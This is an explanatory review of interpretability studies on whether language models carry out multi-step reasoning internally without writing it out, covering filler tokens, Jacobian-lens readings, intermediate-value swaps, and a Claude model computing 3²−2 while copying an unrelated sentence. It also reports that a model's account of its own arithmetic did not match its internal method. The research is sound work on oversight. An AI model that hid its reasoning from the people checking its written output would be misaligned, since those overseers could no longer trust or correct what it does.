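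Moving the filler before the question tests the two explanations. If the benefit comes from work on the problem, it should disappear, whereas a benefit from a general shift like the one Shi and colleagues describe could remain. Baherwani and colleagues tried this with Opus 4.5, using the repeated word "pause" as filler. The filler raised accuracy by 8.9 points on multiplication and 6.7 on arithmetic when it came after the question, but changed it by only +1.6 and −1.6 points when it came before. *Reading Between the Dots* also found no benefit on its tasks from filler placed before the question.

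The same study also copied what DeepSeek V3 had stored at the filler positions for one question into those positions for another, using pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts. With 100 dots as filler, this typically raised the first question's answer from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens for the second question. In 13% of cases, the model answered the second question with the first question's answer. The filler positions therefore held information about the particular question, and the model used it. But this doesn't show how much of the gain in accuracy depended on that information.

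A better control is to keep the filler after the question but block its attention to the question. The benefit should vanish if it comes from work on the problem at the filler positions, and remain if the filler only changes how the network processes the rest of the prompt.

Baherwani and colleagues ran this control on the open model Qwen3-235B, using multiplication problems and no solved examples. Using counting as filler raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. Accuracy was still 60.7% when they blocked the filler from reading any of the earlier text, so almost all of the benefit here must have come from something other than work on the question.

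That result can't answer the question for models that gain much more from filler. DeepSeek V3 would be a better test, because its weights are public and filler doubles its accuracy on the equations. Opus 4.5 would be better still, but only Anthropic can block attention inside it. Until someone runs this control on such models, the best evidence that their gains come mostly from extra computation is that filler placed before the question doesn't help.

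## Tracing and changing intermediate values inside the network

Blocking the filler's attention is an intervention, in which the experimenter changes something inside the network and observes the effect on the answer. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also read its vectors layer by layer to look for intermediate values, instead of inferring them from scores. A network can represent a value without using it, so researchers also replace values to test whether the answer depends on them.

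### How a model adds two numbers

Researchers have studied addition more closely than the other operations that make up arithmetic chains. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, completes "calc: 36+59=". A network's units are hard to interpret because they usually respond to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a stand-in for the model's MLPs from 30 million "features", units that stay inactive on most text and often match one recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they can graph which features influence which others, then test the graph by changing those features in the real model.

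Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One route adds something near 36 to something near 60 and gets a sum near 92. The other adds only the last digits, 6 and 9, which gives a sum ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither route depends on the other's result, so both can use the same layers.

When asked how it got 95, Haiku described the school method of adding the last digits, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while the circuits that do the adding developed separately. A model's explanation of a calculation it did without writing out the steps is therefore poor evidence of the steps it took.

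The look-up for 6 and 9 is also active when nobody has asked for a sum. In a list of references, Haiku had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the experimenters replaced the look-up for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Before doing this addition, the model has to work out that it should add and which numbers to use.

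A sum can also feed into another operation. Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. Its features for 4 + 5 make "9" a more likely output, but other features respond to the unfinished expression, and when they are active, the 9 is used in the multiplication.

Two studies of open models describe single additions in more detail, and at first sight they disagree. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models with six to eight billion parameters represent a number partly as a point on a line and partly as positions on four dials, which have 2, 5, 10 and 100 marks. In symbols, the vector for a number a is approximately

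C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …],

with one cosine and one sine for each dial size T. The matrix C translates these nine numbers into the model's much longer vector. Since a line combined with a circle makes a spiral, they call this a helix.

Numbers on a dial are added by adding their angles. On the dial with ten marks, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. The total is 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5. This dial thus gives the last digit of 36 + 59, much like the look-up in Haiku, while the line and the largest dial give the approximate size of the sum.

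GPT-J, which has 28 layers, adds two numbers in three stages. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, brings both numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. The stages span most of the network, but only about five layers do the adding. A chain of additions wouldn't need all three stages for each sum, because only the final result has to become an answer.

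To test whether the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one addition problem and inserted the helix for a number from a second problem. At the best layer, this raised the score of the second problem's answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they inserted the model's actual vector for that number. The helix worked less well for whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and simple equations, so the models probably also represent numbers in other ways. The detailed account of the stages applies only to GPT-J.

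In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked instead at neurons, the individual units inside the MLPs. They studied four models, including two of the three above. When Llama 3 8B computes 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and many of them slightly raise the score of the correct answer, 158. About 200 neurons per layer in the middle and upper layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to do the arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of these neurons into recognisable types and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm or memorised answers.

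The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 implements a simple heuristic, but it could also be responding to the dial with ten marks. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 resembles Haiku's approximate route. On any of these accounts, the model does a lot of work in parallel to add two numbers, with little serial reasoning.

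### Reading the middle layers

To follow a chain of operations, researchers need to know what the vectors between the first and last layers contain. The simplest tool is the logit lens, which takes the matrix that turns the last layer's vector into token scores and applies it to a vector from a middle layer, as if the network had stopped there. This works fairly well in the upper layers, but the results are often gibberish in the lower layers, which encode information differently.

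The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, which researchers train so that the lens's prediction matches the model's final output. This makes it good at predicting the answer early but bad at finding intermediate values, because it tends to replace them with the answer.

*Verbalizable Representations*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced a third method, the Jacobian lens, in 2026. It also corrects for the differences between layers, but it bases the correction on how small changes to a middle-layer vector affect the final vectors. A Jacobian is a table of these effects, with one entry for each pair of a middle-layer number and a final-layer number. If raising a number in layer 50 by 0.01 raises a number in the final layer by 0.02, the entry for that pair is 2.

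For each layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues average these tables:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

where h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final vector at the same position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 pieces of text, each 128 tokens long. To read a vector h, they compute

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h)).

Here W is the fixed matrix that produces the token scores, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Leaving out J_ℓ gives the logit lens.

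Averaging over texts matters because a single text would mix the model's general tendency to output a word with that word's particular role in the text. Including later positions also matters, because a model may represent a concept that it isn't about to output. The result is a list of words that a vector makes the model more likely to output now or later, even if it never outputs them in this case.

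The three lenses gave different results on a question whose answer was "red" and whose unstated intermediate step was "Mars". The Jacobian lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively higher layers. The logit lens returned "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only fragments of words further down. The tuned lens mostly returned "red", starting well below the middle of the network.

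Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, explains this difference in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which he wrote at Anthropic's request. The tuned lens learns what usually follows when a model represents a concept, including what later layers will compute from it. The Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that computation, so it stays closer to what the vector contains at that layer.

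Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts whose known intermediate concepts appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens found more of these concepts than the other two lenses on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop questions but substantial on the set that tests the order of operations in arithmetic.

The Jacobian lens can only find concepts that have a one-token name, so "blackmail" shows up as "black". A later variant handles longer words, but the experimenters have to list them in advance. In about the first third of the layers, the lens finds almost no recognizable concepts, and it's unclear whether they are absent or the lens can't detect them. When the lens lists several relevant words, it doesn't show how they relate to each other.

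### Three values in the right order

The clearest case of a hidden calculation is Opus 4.5's answer to "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100 by percentage of depth. At the last position, 21, 42 and 49 do not appear in the lens for about the first third of the network, then rise together. They separate at around layer 71, where 21 becomes the top word. About eight layers later 42 becomes the top word, and 49 does so only in the final layers.

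The sequence could in principle be an artefact of the lens, so the experimenters repeated the test without it. They averaged the model's vectors over many prompts in which the first sum was 21, and over many in which it was another number. They then subtracted the first average from the second and added the result to the vectors at a single layer. If the other number is 30, for example, the answer should change from 49 to 67.

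Changing 21 worked at around layer 71 and had no effect much earlier or later. Changing 42 worked at around layer 79, and changing 49 worked only in the last few layers. The model therefore uses each value at the same depth where the lens finds it. Changing 21 after layer 79 is probably too late because the model has already doubled it.

The timing is less precise than it looks. Gurnee and colleagues sampled only 25 layers, so the eight layers between 21 and 42 on their scale are two readings apart. Nanda notes that the steps may overlap more than they appear to in the graph, though he found the order of the values particularly convincing.

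Further tests used the same expression on another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and showed how the intermediate values depend on each other. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model much more likely to answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it much more likely to answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. In each case, the model carried out the remaining operations on the substituted number. If inserting 63 had simply pushed the model towards a particular answer, both replacements should have had the same effect.

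The model also seems to combine the multiplication sign and the 2 into a single operation before using it. The lens shows "doubled", and replacing it with "tripled" changes the answer to 70 (21 × 3 + 7). Preparing an operation before its input is ready can shorten a chain of steps, but here the model still computed 42 and used it in the last addition.

The first addition is harder to see. The lens shows 21 already computed, and replacing 4 or 17 has essentially no effect. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that this step happens in a form the lens can't decode. Replacing 7 has a partial effect. In their graph of the calculation, most of the influence on the answer passes through parts of the vectors that the lens can't decode, so the three values it shows are only part of the process.

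These results meet the definition of hidden serial reasoning, but they don't show how many more steps would fit in one forward pass. If each new operation took another eight layers after layer 71, Opus 4.5 would run out of layers after about four operations. But in the forum experiment that measured its limit, it solved half the problems with about five operations. On longer problems, it may start earlier, use fewer layers for each step or combine some operations, but tracing one short expression isn't enough to tell which.

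### Swapping a spider for an ant

Two-hop questions allow similar tests with facts instead of numbers. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so recall and reasoning can both contribute to the same answer. Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples from cases where the method worked, and they estimate that it gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of prompts.

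The Jacobian lens makes swaps simpler because each word has its own vector at each layer. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the missing link is "spider". Let V be a matrix with the vectors for "spider" and "ant" as its columns. The experimenters first compute how much of each the activation h contains:

c = V⁺h,

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which finds the two amounts that fit best. They then exchange the amounts and put them back:

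h_new = h + V(c_swapped − c).

If h contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap leaves it with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant" and changes nothing else. The swap is made at every position, and the pass then continues. Claude's top answer changes from 8 to 6.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated this with 50 two-hop questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to the one implied by the replacement in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps with the logit lens or the tuned lens succeeded much less often.

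Replacing "spider" with "ant" might change the answer only because the vector for "ant" already partly encodes "6". If so, swapping the intermediate and swapping the answer should work at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, however, swapping the intermediate took effect earlier, by about 17% of the network's depth. The model therefore uses "spider" over a range of layers before it has computed "8".

Most of a model's representation of a concept lies outside the directions that the lens can identify, so the experimenters tested whether the rest also affects the model's answers. For each of 90 questions, they measured the representation of the unstated intermediate step without using the lens, then split it into a part that a few lens vectors can express and a remainder. The lens part made up only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed 61% of the answers. Swapping the remainder changed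 28%, and this fell to 6% when they prevented the lens part from changing in response. For two-hop questions, at least, the lens part seems to have most of the effect on the answer.

An intermediate step can be a medical diagnosis rather than a simple fact. In one prompt, Haiku 3.5 read about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain. Asked for one more symptom to check, it suggested visual disturbances. The features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the word didn't appear in the text. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits another possible diagnosis, a disorder of the bile system.

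In another test, Sonnet 4.5 received a list of earlier choices between A and B, ending in A, and a statement that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. It had to decide whether to repeat the last choice or switch, and reply with one letter. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these plans between the two versions reversed the letter in both. The model had to interpret the outcome, choose a plan and convert the plan into a letter, so the chain is longer than in a two-hop question, although each step is easy.

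All these swaps changed the vectors at several or all positions, so they are evidence about a forward pass in the wide sense.

### Removing everything the lens finds

Swaps test one concept at a time. To see which tasks need such concepts, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each position over a range of layers in Sonnet 4.5. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to write, because removing those would have damaged its output instead of its reasoning. They tested three strengths of removal, each covering a different number of layers.

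Two-hop accuracy fell from nearly perfect to near zero at the highest strength. The model was still almost as good at judging whether a review was positive, finding an answer in a passage and answering multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. It also continued ordinary text mostly as before. But its translations, summaries and analogies got much worse, scoring well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

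The experiment also included the GSM8K maths problems, where removing the lens vectors harmed direct answers much more than answers with written working. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model that writes down its intermediate results no longer has to hold them internally. This fits the limit on path length.

The difference may also arise because a damaged model that writes out its solution can repeat a step or notice a mistake, whereas a direct answer has to be right the first time. Some of the gap might therefore remain if the experimenters damaged the network in a way unrelated to intermediate values. The swaps are better evidence that particular values matter, because experimenters can use the swapped-in value to predict which wrong answer the model will give. The removal results add evidence that such values matter on many kinds of task that were not designed to have one missing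 link.

### When the intermediate values don't appear

An earlier study came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, gave the open model Qwen2.5-72B short chains of additions and subtractions, such as

E = 8; D = E − 5; C = D + 2; B = C + 5; A = B − 1,

and asked for the value of A, which is 9. The model had to answer directly. Yu generated 2,000 of these problems and used 1,600 to train a simple classifier for each layer and each step. The classifier had to predict the result of the step from the vector at the last position of the prompt, choosing among the numbers from 0 to 19.

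The classifiers found the starting value and the final answer in the upper layers. When there was more than one intermediate value, they could hardly find the intermediate values, although the model often answered correctly. Yu concluded that the model probably guesses from experience instead of working through the steps.

Yu studied a version of Mistral 7B that had been trained with Deng and colleagues' stepwise internalisation to answer without writing out its working. The intermediate values appeared in order, each in a higher layer than the one before. On longer problems, each value appeared in a later layer, and on five-step problems the model ran out of layers before it finished the computation.

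Yu also rewrote the problems without making them any harder for a person. One version listed the equations in reverse order, and another divided every number by ten. Accuracy fell in almost every case, in per cent:

| Model | Steps | Original | Reversed | Divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 99.8 | 89.0 | 90.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4 | 83.2 | 41.9 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5 | 65.2 | 14.9 | 59.1 |
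| Mistral 7B, internalised | 3 | 78.2 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| Mistral 7B, internalised | 4 | 31.9 | 4.7 | 15.2 |
| Mistral 7B, internalised | 5 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 5.4 |

Qwen got 65% of the five-step problems right. Random guesses among the 20 possible answers would be right about 5% of the time, so Qwen must have calculated something rather than guessed. It may have added all the numbers with their signs, 8 − 5 + 2 + 5 − 1, without computing the values of D, C and B. Lin and colleagues found a shortcut like this in their small model.

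However, adding signed numbers works equally well in any order, while Qwen's accuracy collapsed when the equations were reversed. This suggests that the model relied on the order of the text, perhaps by working out each value at the end of its equation. The intermediate values would then be at earlier positions, and the last position would need only the most recent one. Yu examined only the last position and would have missed the earlier values. But the reversed problems may also have been harder simply because they look unusual, so the accuracy scores can't prove this explanation.

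To save computing power, Yu compressed the model's weights and averaged the vectors of neighbouring layers, which could also have hidden some intermediate values. But the classifiers still found the first and last values, so compression alone is unlikely to explain why they didn't find the others. Yu's result suggests that a correct answer to a chain of sums doesn't guarantee a series of intermediate values at the position that gives the answer.

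In the Anthropic study, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether different operations use the same representation by replacing "France" with "China" in several prompts. The model then gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Such swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 cases with countries but failed in all 48 with number words at normal strength. Across countries, months, animals and number words together, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and doubling the strength raised this to 101.

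Most of the failures occurred where the lens had barely detected the original word before the swap. To explain this, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers in activity that the lens can't read, or may represent them in directions that don't match the vectors for number words.

Research on smaller models makes the second explanation plausible. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B represent each digit of a number separately, as a position on a circle. They could recover all the digits from a model's vector for a number in just over 90% of cases, but could read the whole number as a single value less than 1% of the time.

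The models' mistakes follow the same pattern. The correct answer to 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and a model is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 834. When Levy and Geva turned one digit halfway around its circle, for example changing 375 into 325, Llama produced the intended number in 10–15% of cases and came close in about half. These circles therefore affect the output, but the model may also represent numbers in other ways.

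If Claude represents numbers in a similar way, the vector that makes it more likely to say "seven" may capture little of what it uses to calculate. But this can't be true of all calculations, because swapping 21 and 42 in Sonnet 4.5 changed the answer as expected. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using the number, though a successful swap is strong evidence that it is.

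### An attempt to repeat the results on an open model

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tried to reproduce the findings before Anthropic published them. They built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers, from only 25 pieces of text. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda reports that they replicated the core claims, including the experiments in which a model represents a concept in one language and answers in another.

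The results most relevant to hidden chains replicated less well. The arithmetic experiment and one on planning rhymes failed to replicate. On two-hop questions, swapping the intermediate value changed the answer somewhat, but swapping the answer itself always worked better.

Nanda takes this last result seriously because it fits a simpler explanation. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might detect something like "Frenchness" and, in parallel, detect that the answer should be a capital. Adding the two could give "Paris" without a step from France to Paris. Swapping "France" for another country would then work only because it also changes the "Frenchness".

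He thinks this is unlikely in the Claude models, because the intermediate swap takes effect earlier than the answer swap. For Qwen, he suspects the questions were the problem. The model could answer only fairly easy ones, which often involved pairs like France and Paris whose vectors in the model are closely related. Harder questions might separate the two explanations, but only if Qwen could answer them.

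The failure on arithmetic is harder to interpret. Nanda thinks Qwen may be too weak or his team may have made a mistake. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, an online demonstration, includes a Qwen model that answers the spider question correctly without writing any reasoning, so such models can answer at least some two-hop questions in one pass. The forum post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports another failure, but GPT-2 is so small and old that the result is weak evidence about current models.

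Nanda nevertheless finds it convincing that models keep some intermediate values in a shared format that many parts of the network can read and write, which is the main claim. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce some false positives, and doubts that every detail will generalise to other models. He adds that the lens finds values but not the procedure that produced them. It can show that 21 came before 42, but researchers have to change the 21 to learn whether the 42 depends on it.

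The independent evidence therefore supports the method more strongly than it supports the longest chain, 21 then 42 then 49, which researchers have so far found only in Claude models.

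## A calculation carried out while the model copies an unrelated sentence

When Claude Opus 4.5 completes "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, it writes the result of the calculation. In another experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while focusing on evaluating 3² − 2. The model wrote only the sentence. The researchers looked for the calculation with the Jacobian lens, which turns an internal vector into a list of words.

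They read the vectors partway through "crookedly", which the model writes as the tokens "cr", "ook" and "edly". At "ook", the lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" in the lowest readable layers, "nine" higher up and "seven" higher still, with "answer" and "equals" nearby. The numbers appear in the order of the calculation, since 3² is 9 and 9 − 2 is 7. In the last few layers the lens switched to "edly", the token the model was about to write.

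When the instruction was to concentrate on citrus fruits instead, "orange" was the top word at "ook" over a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes ranked just below it. The lens output also included "thinking", "imagine" and "focused", which describe the activity rather than the fruit.

The numbers can't be guesses at the next token, because the sentence contains no numbers. Their order doesn't depend on the Jacobian lens either, since the simpler logit lens also shows "nine" and then "seven" on this prompt, although it doesn't show "arithmetic" and "math" in the layers below.

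The copied sentence works like filler because the prompt dictates every token, so the text can't carry a 9 from one pass to the next. However, this experiment has no answer that the extra positions could make more accurate.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the mathematical activity as happening "entirely internally". That is right in that neither number appears in the text, but it is less certain that the model did the sum while copying, or that it did a sum at all.

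### How often the answer appears

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test over many trials with three kinds of task. The model had to think of members of a category, such as citrus fruits, while copying, evaluate an expression while copying, or count the characters in each line of a passage it was reading. They told the model to focus on the task in some prompts, told it that the task was irrelevant in others, and said neither in a third group.

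For the two copying tasks, a trial counted as a success if the target word ranked first in the lens's list at any layer and any position. Trials almost never succeeded without an instruction, but a substantial fraction did when the prompt included an instruction to focus, and larger models generally did better. When the prompt described the task as irrelevant, the success rate was much lower but still above zero.

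A trial counts as a hit if "seven" ranks first at least once. The sentence about the painting has about a dozen tokens, and the study sampled 25 layers, so "seven" has roughly 300 chances to do so. Chance hits seem to be rare, because the score without an instruction was close to zero. But the rule can hide large differences between instructions, because a trial in which "seven" ranks first once gets the same score as one in which it stays first for the whole sentence.

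The increase with model size is also ambiguous. Larger models may be better at calculating or at keeping a result available, or their vectors may match the lens's words more closely.

### When the prompt only mentions the target

According to Anthropic's summary, the comparison for unwanted thoughts is a prompt that never mentions the concept. Unlike such a prompt, an instruction to evaluate 3² − 2 both contains the expression and tells the model to do something. To separate these two differences, Gurnee and colleagues added prompts that mention the target but give no instruction.

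On the category and arithmetic tasks, a mention alone brought the target to the top of the list in most trials, and an instruction to focus raised the rate only modestly. This control shows that most of the effect doesn't depend on the model following an instruction to calculate.

The description of this control doesn't make clear whether the prompt that "names the target" contains the arithmetic expression or its value. If the prompt contained the word "seven", the lens could later find "seven" without the model having calculated anything. The expression seems more likely, because in the other conditions it replaces X in phrases such as "concentrate on X while you write". If so, the model evaluates small sums without being asked, and hidden arithmetic may be more common than an experiment about following instructions suggests.

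Telling the model not to think about the target had almost no effect compared with just mentioning it. Telling it that the target was irrelevant reduced the rate well below the rate for a mention in every model. All these prompts contain the target, so its presence can't explain the difference. This is better evidence of control than the comparison between an instruction and no mention, but it only shows that the models can lower the rate.

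Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers behind the lens, had tried a simpler version in 2025. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, several Claude models wrote a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". Lindsey compared each model's vectors at each token with a vector for aquariums obtained from other prompts, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

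In Claude Opus 4.1, about two thirds of the way up the network, the similarity was clearly higher when the model had to think about aquariums than when it had to avoid thinking about them, though even in the second case it was slightly above zero. The strength varied a lot across tokens and sentences. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. Other prompts that put the word in positive or negative phrases produced a much smaller difference or none, so the tone of the surrounding words doesn't explain the result.

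The two studies seem to disagree about the effect of "don't think" instructions, perhaps because they used different measures. Lindsey found a clear difference between telling the model to think about a concept and telling it not to. In the later study, the target appeared about as often when the model was told not to think about it as when the prompt merely mentioned it, and only somewhat less often than when the model was told to focus on it. Lindsey averaged the strength of the concept over the sentence, while the later score requires the target to appear only once, anywhere. A model could therefore represent aquariums faintly in one condition and strongly in the other, and still pass the later test both times.

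In Opus 4 and 4.1, the concept faded to its normal level by the final layer, so it had practically no influence on the output. Similarly, "seven" is replaced by "edly". The experiment is evidence that a model's internal content can differ from its text, but it involves no intermediate values. "Aquariums" is in the prompt, so the model only has to keep the word available.

A word can also appear in the lens without much of the representation that normally accompanies it. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. The word "python" became much stronger in the lens. They also built a separate measure of whether code is in Python, which excluded everything the lens can read. Real Python code changed this measure, but the instruction hardly did. Tests with verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters gave the same pattern.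 The instruction seems to add a label without changing how the model represents the code itself. "Seven" at a copied token could likewise be a label, with no calculation at that token.

Gurnee and colleagues also told the model not to think about a concept while copying the sentence. They tested 40 concepts, including the Golden Gate Bridge, and the concept appeared in the lens almost every time. In the finished model, words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the same model before it was trained as an assistant. These words did not appear in either model when it was told to think about the concept.

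Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as the model monitoring its own thoughts. They add that the words may be a reaction to the prohibition itself rather than to the failure to follow it. These trials can't distinguish the two explanations, because suppression almost never succeeded. The milder wording does reduce the unwanted concept, so the experimenters could check whether "damn" also appears in the milder-wording trials where the concept is absent.

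### Counting characters without writing the count

Counting gives better evidence that a task can determine what the lens finds, because the number isn't in the prompt. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 had to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. At the end of a 40-character line, the lens first showed "lines", "sentence" and "length", then "forty" in higher layers. Nearby numbers such as 39, 41 and 43 also appeared, so the count was approximate.

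The score for this task is precision, the share of top-ranked numbers that match the true length. It varied a lot with the wording of the instruction, from 14% to 56% for Opus 4.5. Some prompts directly asked the model to count the characters, while others asked it to work out the column number, which may have been less clear.

Most tokens contain several characters, and a network can add up their lengths in pairs, so a count of 40 doesn't mean the model took 40 hidden steps. Models may have learned to count in parallel because they need to track line length when they continue a text with regular line breaks.

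Gurnee and colleagues used this to test whether the number in the lens matters. They gave the model 11 short passages with three different tasks: continuing the passage, stating the length of a line, and giving the first letter of that length written as a word. For one passage, the correct answers to the last two tasks were 46 and F, for "forty-six".

When the model only continued the passage, it broke the line at about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When it had to state the length, numbers appeared at 20 positions. They appeared at more positions when it had to give the first letter, although it never wrote a number.

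The experimenters then replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding one in the sixties. The line breaks stayed where they were, but the stated length changed from 46 to 65 and the letter from F to S. So the model uses the count both to break lines and to answer questions about length, but only the answers depend on the numbers in the lens. The letter is the more interesting result for hidden reasoning, because the model has to estimate the length, turn it into a word and find the first letter. But every number in the forties and fifties starts with F, so the model doesn't need an exact count to answer correctly.

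This experiment shows that the number appears only when the task calls for it and that changing the number changes the result. The experiment with 3² − 2 leaves both questions open. The test is much easier to carry out here, though, because the model's answer contains the result.

### Two tasks during one sentence

The study also gave the model two things to do while copying. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) had proposed a test of this kind in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of consciousness behind the study. They note that in people, attending to one thing interferes with attending to another, so they expected interference if a model had to hold two concepts at once.

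Two concepts did not interfere with each other. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to think about citrus fruits and farm animals, words for both appeared at "ook", and neither appeared two tokens later, at "on". At tokens where one topic was in the lens's top ten, the other was too 46% of the time, compared with an expected 53% that the experimenters calculated from prompts that gave each instruction on its own.

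A concept and a calculation interfered with each other. When the model had to think about citrus fruits and evaluate 3² − 2, fruit words appeared at the token "ook" and the answer at "on". The concept and the answer appeared at the same token only 9% of the time, compared with an expected 29%. The interference affected the calculation more than the concept. The answer reached the top five somewhere in the sentence in 95% of trials when the calculation was the only task, but in 72% when the model also had to think about a concept.

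Dehaene and colleagues read this as a sign of limited capacity, with only a moderate loss of performance. Part of the result may also be an artefact of looking only at the top ten entries. A number often appears with neighbouring numbers and with words such as "answer" and "equals", and if these fill the list, "orange" drops out even when its vector is as strong as before. Two concepts can evidently share the list, so this explanation is uncertain. Measuring the strength of each vector would be a better test than counting places in the list.

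The drop from 95% to 72% is harder to explain this way, because the answer could have appeared at any point in the sentence. Calculating, or making the result available, seems to need something that thinking about a fruit also uses.

### Worked out at the copied word or fetched from the instruction

The instruction comes before the copied sentence, so the model processes "3² − 2" before it writes "The". It may work out the 7 then and store it, so that attention only has to retrieve it at "ook". Or attention may bring the 3, the square and the 2 to "ook", and the model may do the calculation there.

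We can't tell from the order of "nine" and "seven" which of these happens. In each layer, attention at a copied token reads vectors of the same depth at earlier positions. Suppose the expression's positions contain nine after layer 50 and seven after layer 60 (again with invented numbers). Attention at "ook" can then fetch nine from layer 51 and seven from layer 61. The lens would show nine before seven at "ook" even though no arithmetic took place there.

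Another test in the study suggests that the model can make a choice before its reply begins, which makes it plausible that it can also calculate a small sum that early. In seven prompts, the user told the model to think of something from a category and not to reveal it yet. While the model was processing the user's message, the item it later named was already at or near the top of the lens's list. This was typically not the case before the model was trained as an assistant.

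Gurnee and colleagues identified attention heads, about 1% of those in the relevant layers, that copy lens-readable contents from one position to another. They planted a concept in the user's message and asked the model whether it had noticed anything. The model named the concept in 54% of trials with these heads active and in 9% with them switched off. Switching off other heads at random did not lower the rate.

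The interference between tasks is some evidence that the model does some work on the sum at the copied tokens. If the 7 were already stored, the model would only have to fetch it like another word, and two words can share a token without interfering. A calculation and a concept, however, tend not to appear at the same token. This evidence is weak because the model may store a number differently from a fruit, and because the number may have crowded out the fruit.

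The first check is whether the lens finds "seven" at the positions of the expression itself. If it doesn't, fetching becomes less likely, though the model could still store the number in a form the lens can't read.

Patching would be more decisive. The experimenters could run the model on a second prompt with 5² − 2, which is 23, and record the vectors at the expression's positions in the upper layers, where the result should be ready. They would then substitute these vectors into the first run, leaving the lower layers unchanged. If the model copies a finished result to the "ook" position, the lens there should now show 23. If it calculates the result at "ook" using digits from the lower layers, the lens should still show 7. Patching at different depths would also reveal a mixture, such as copying 9 to "ook" and subtracting 2 there.

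If the model fetches the 7, it did the calculation while processing the instruction and kept the result available while writing the unrelated sentence. If it works out the 7 at "ook", it calculates and copies in the same forward pass. A person who sees only the sentence would notice neither, but only the second case means that the model can run a new chain of steps while writing about something else.

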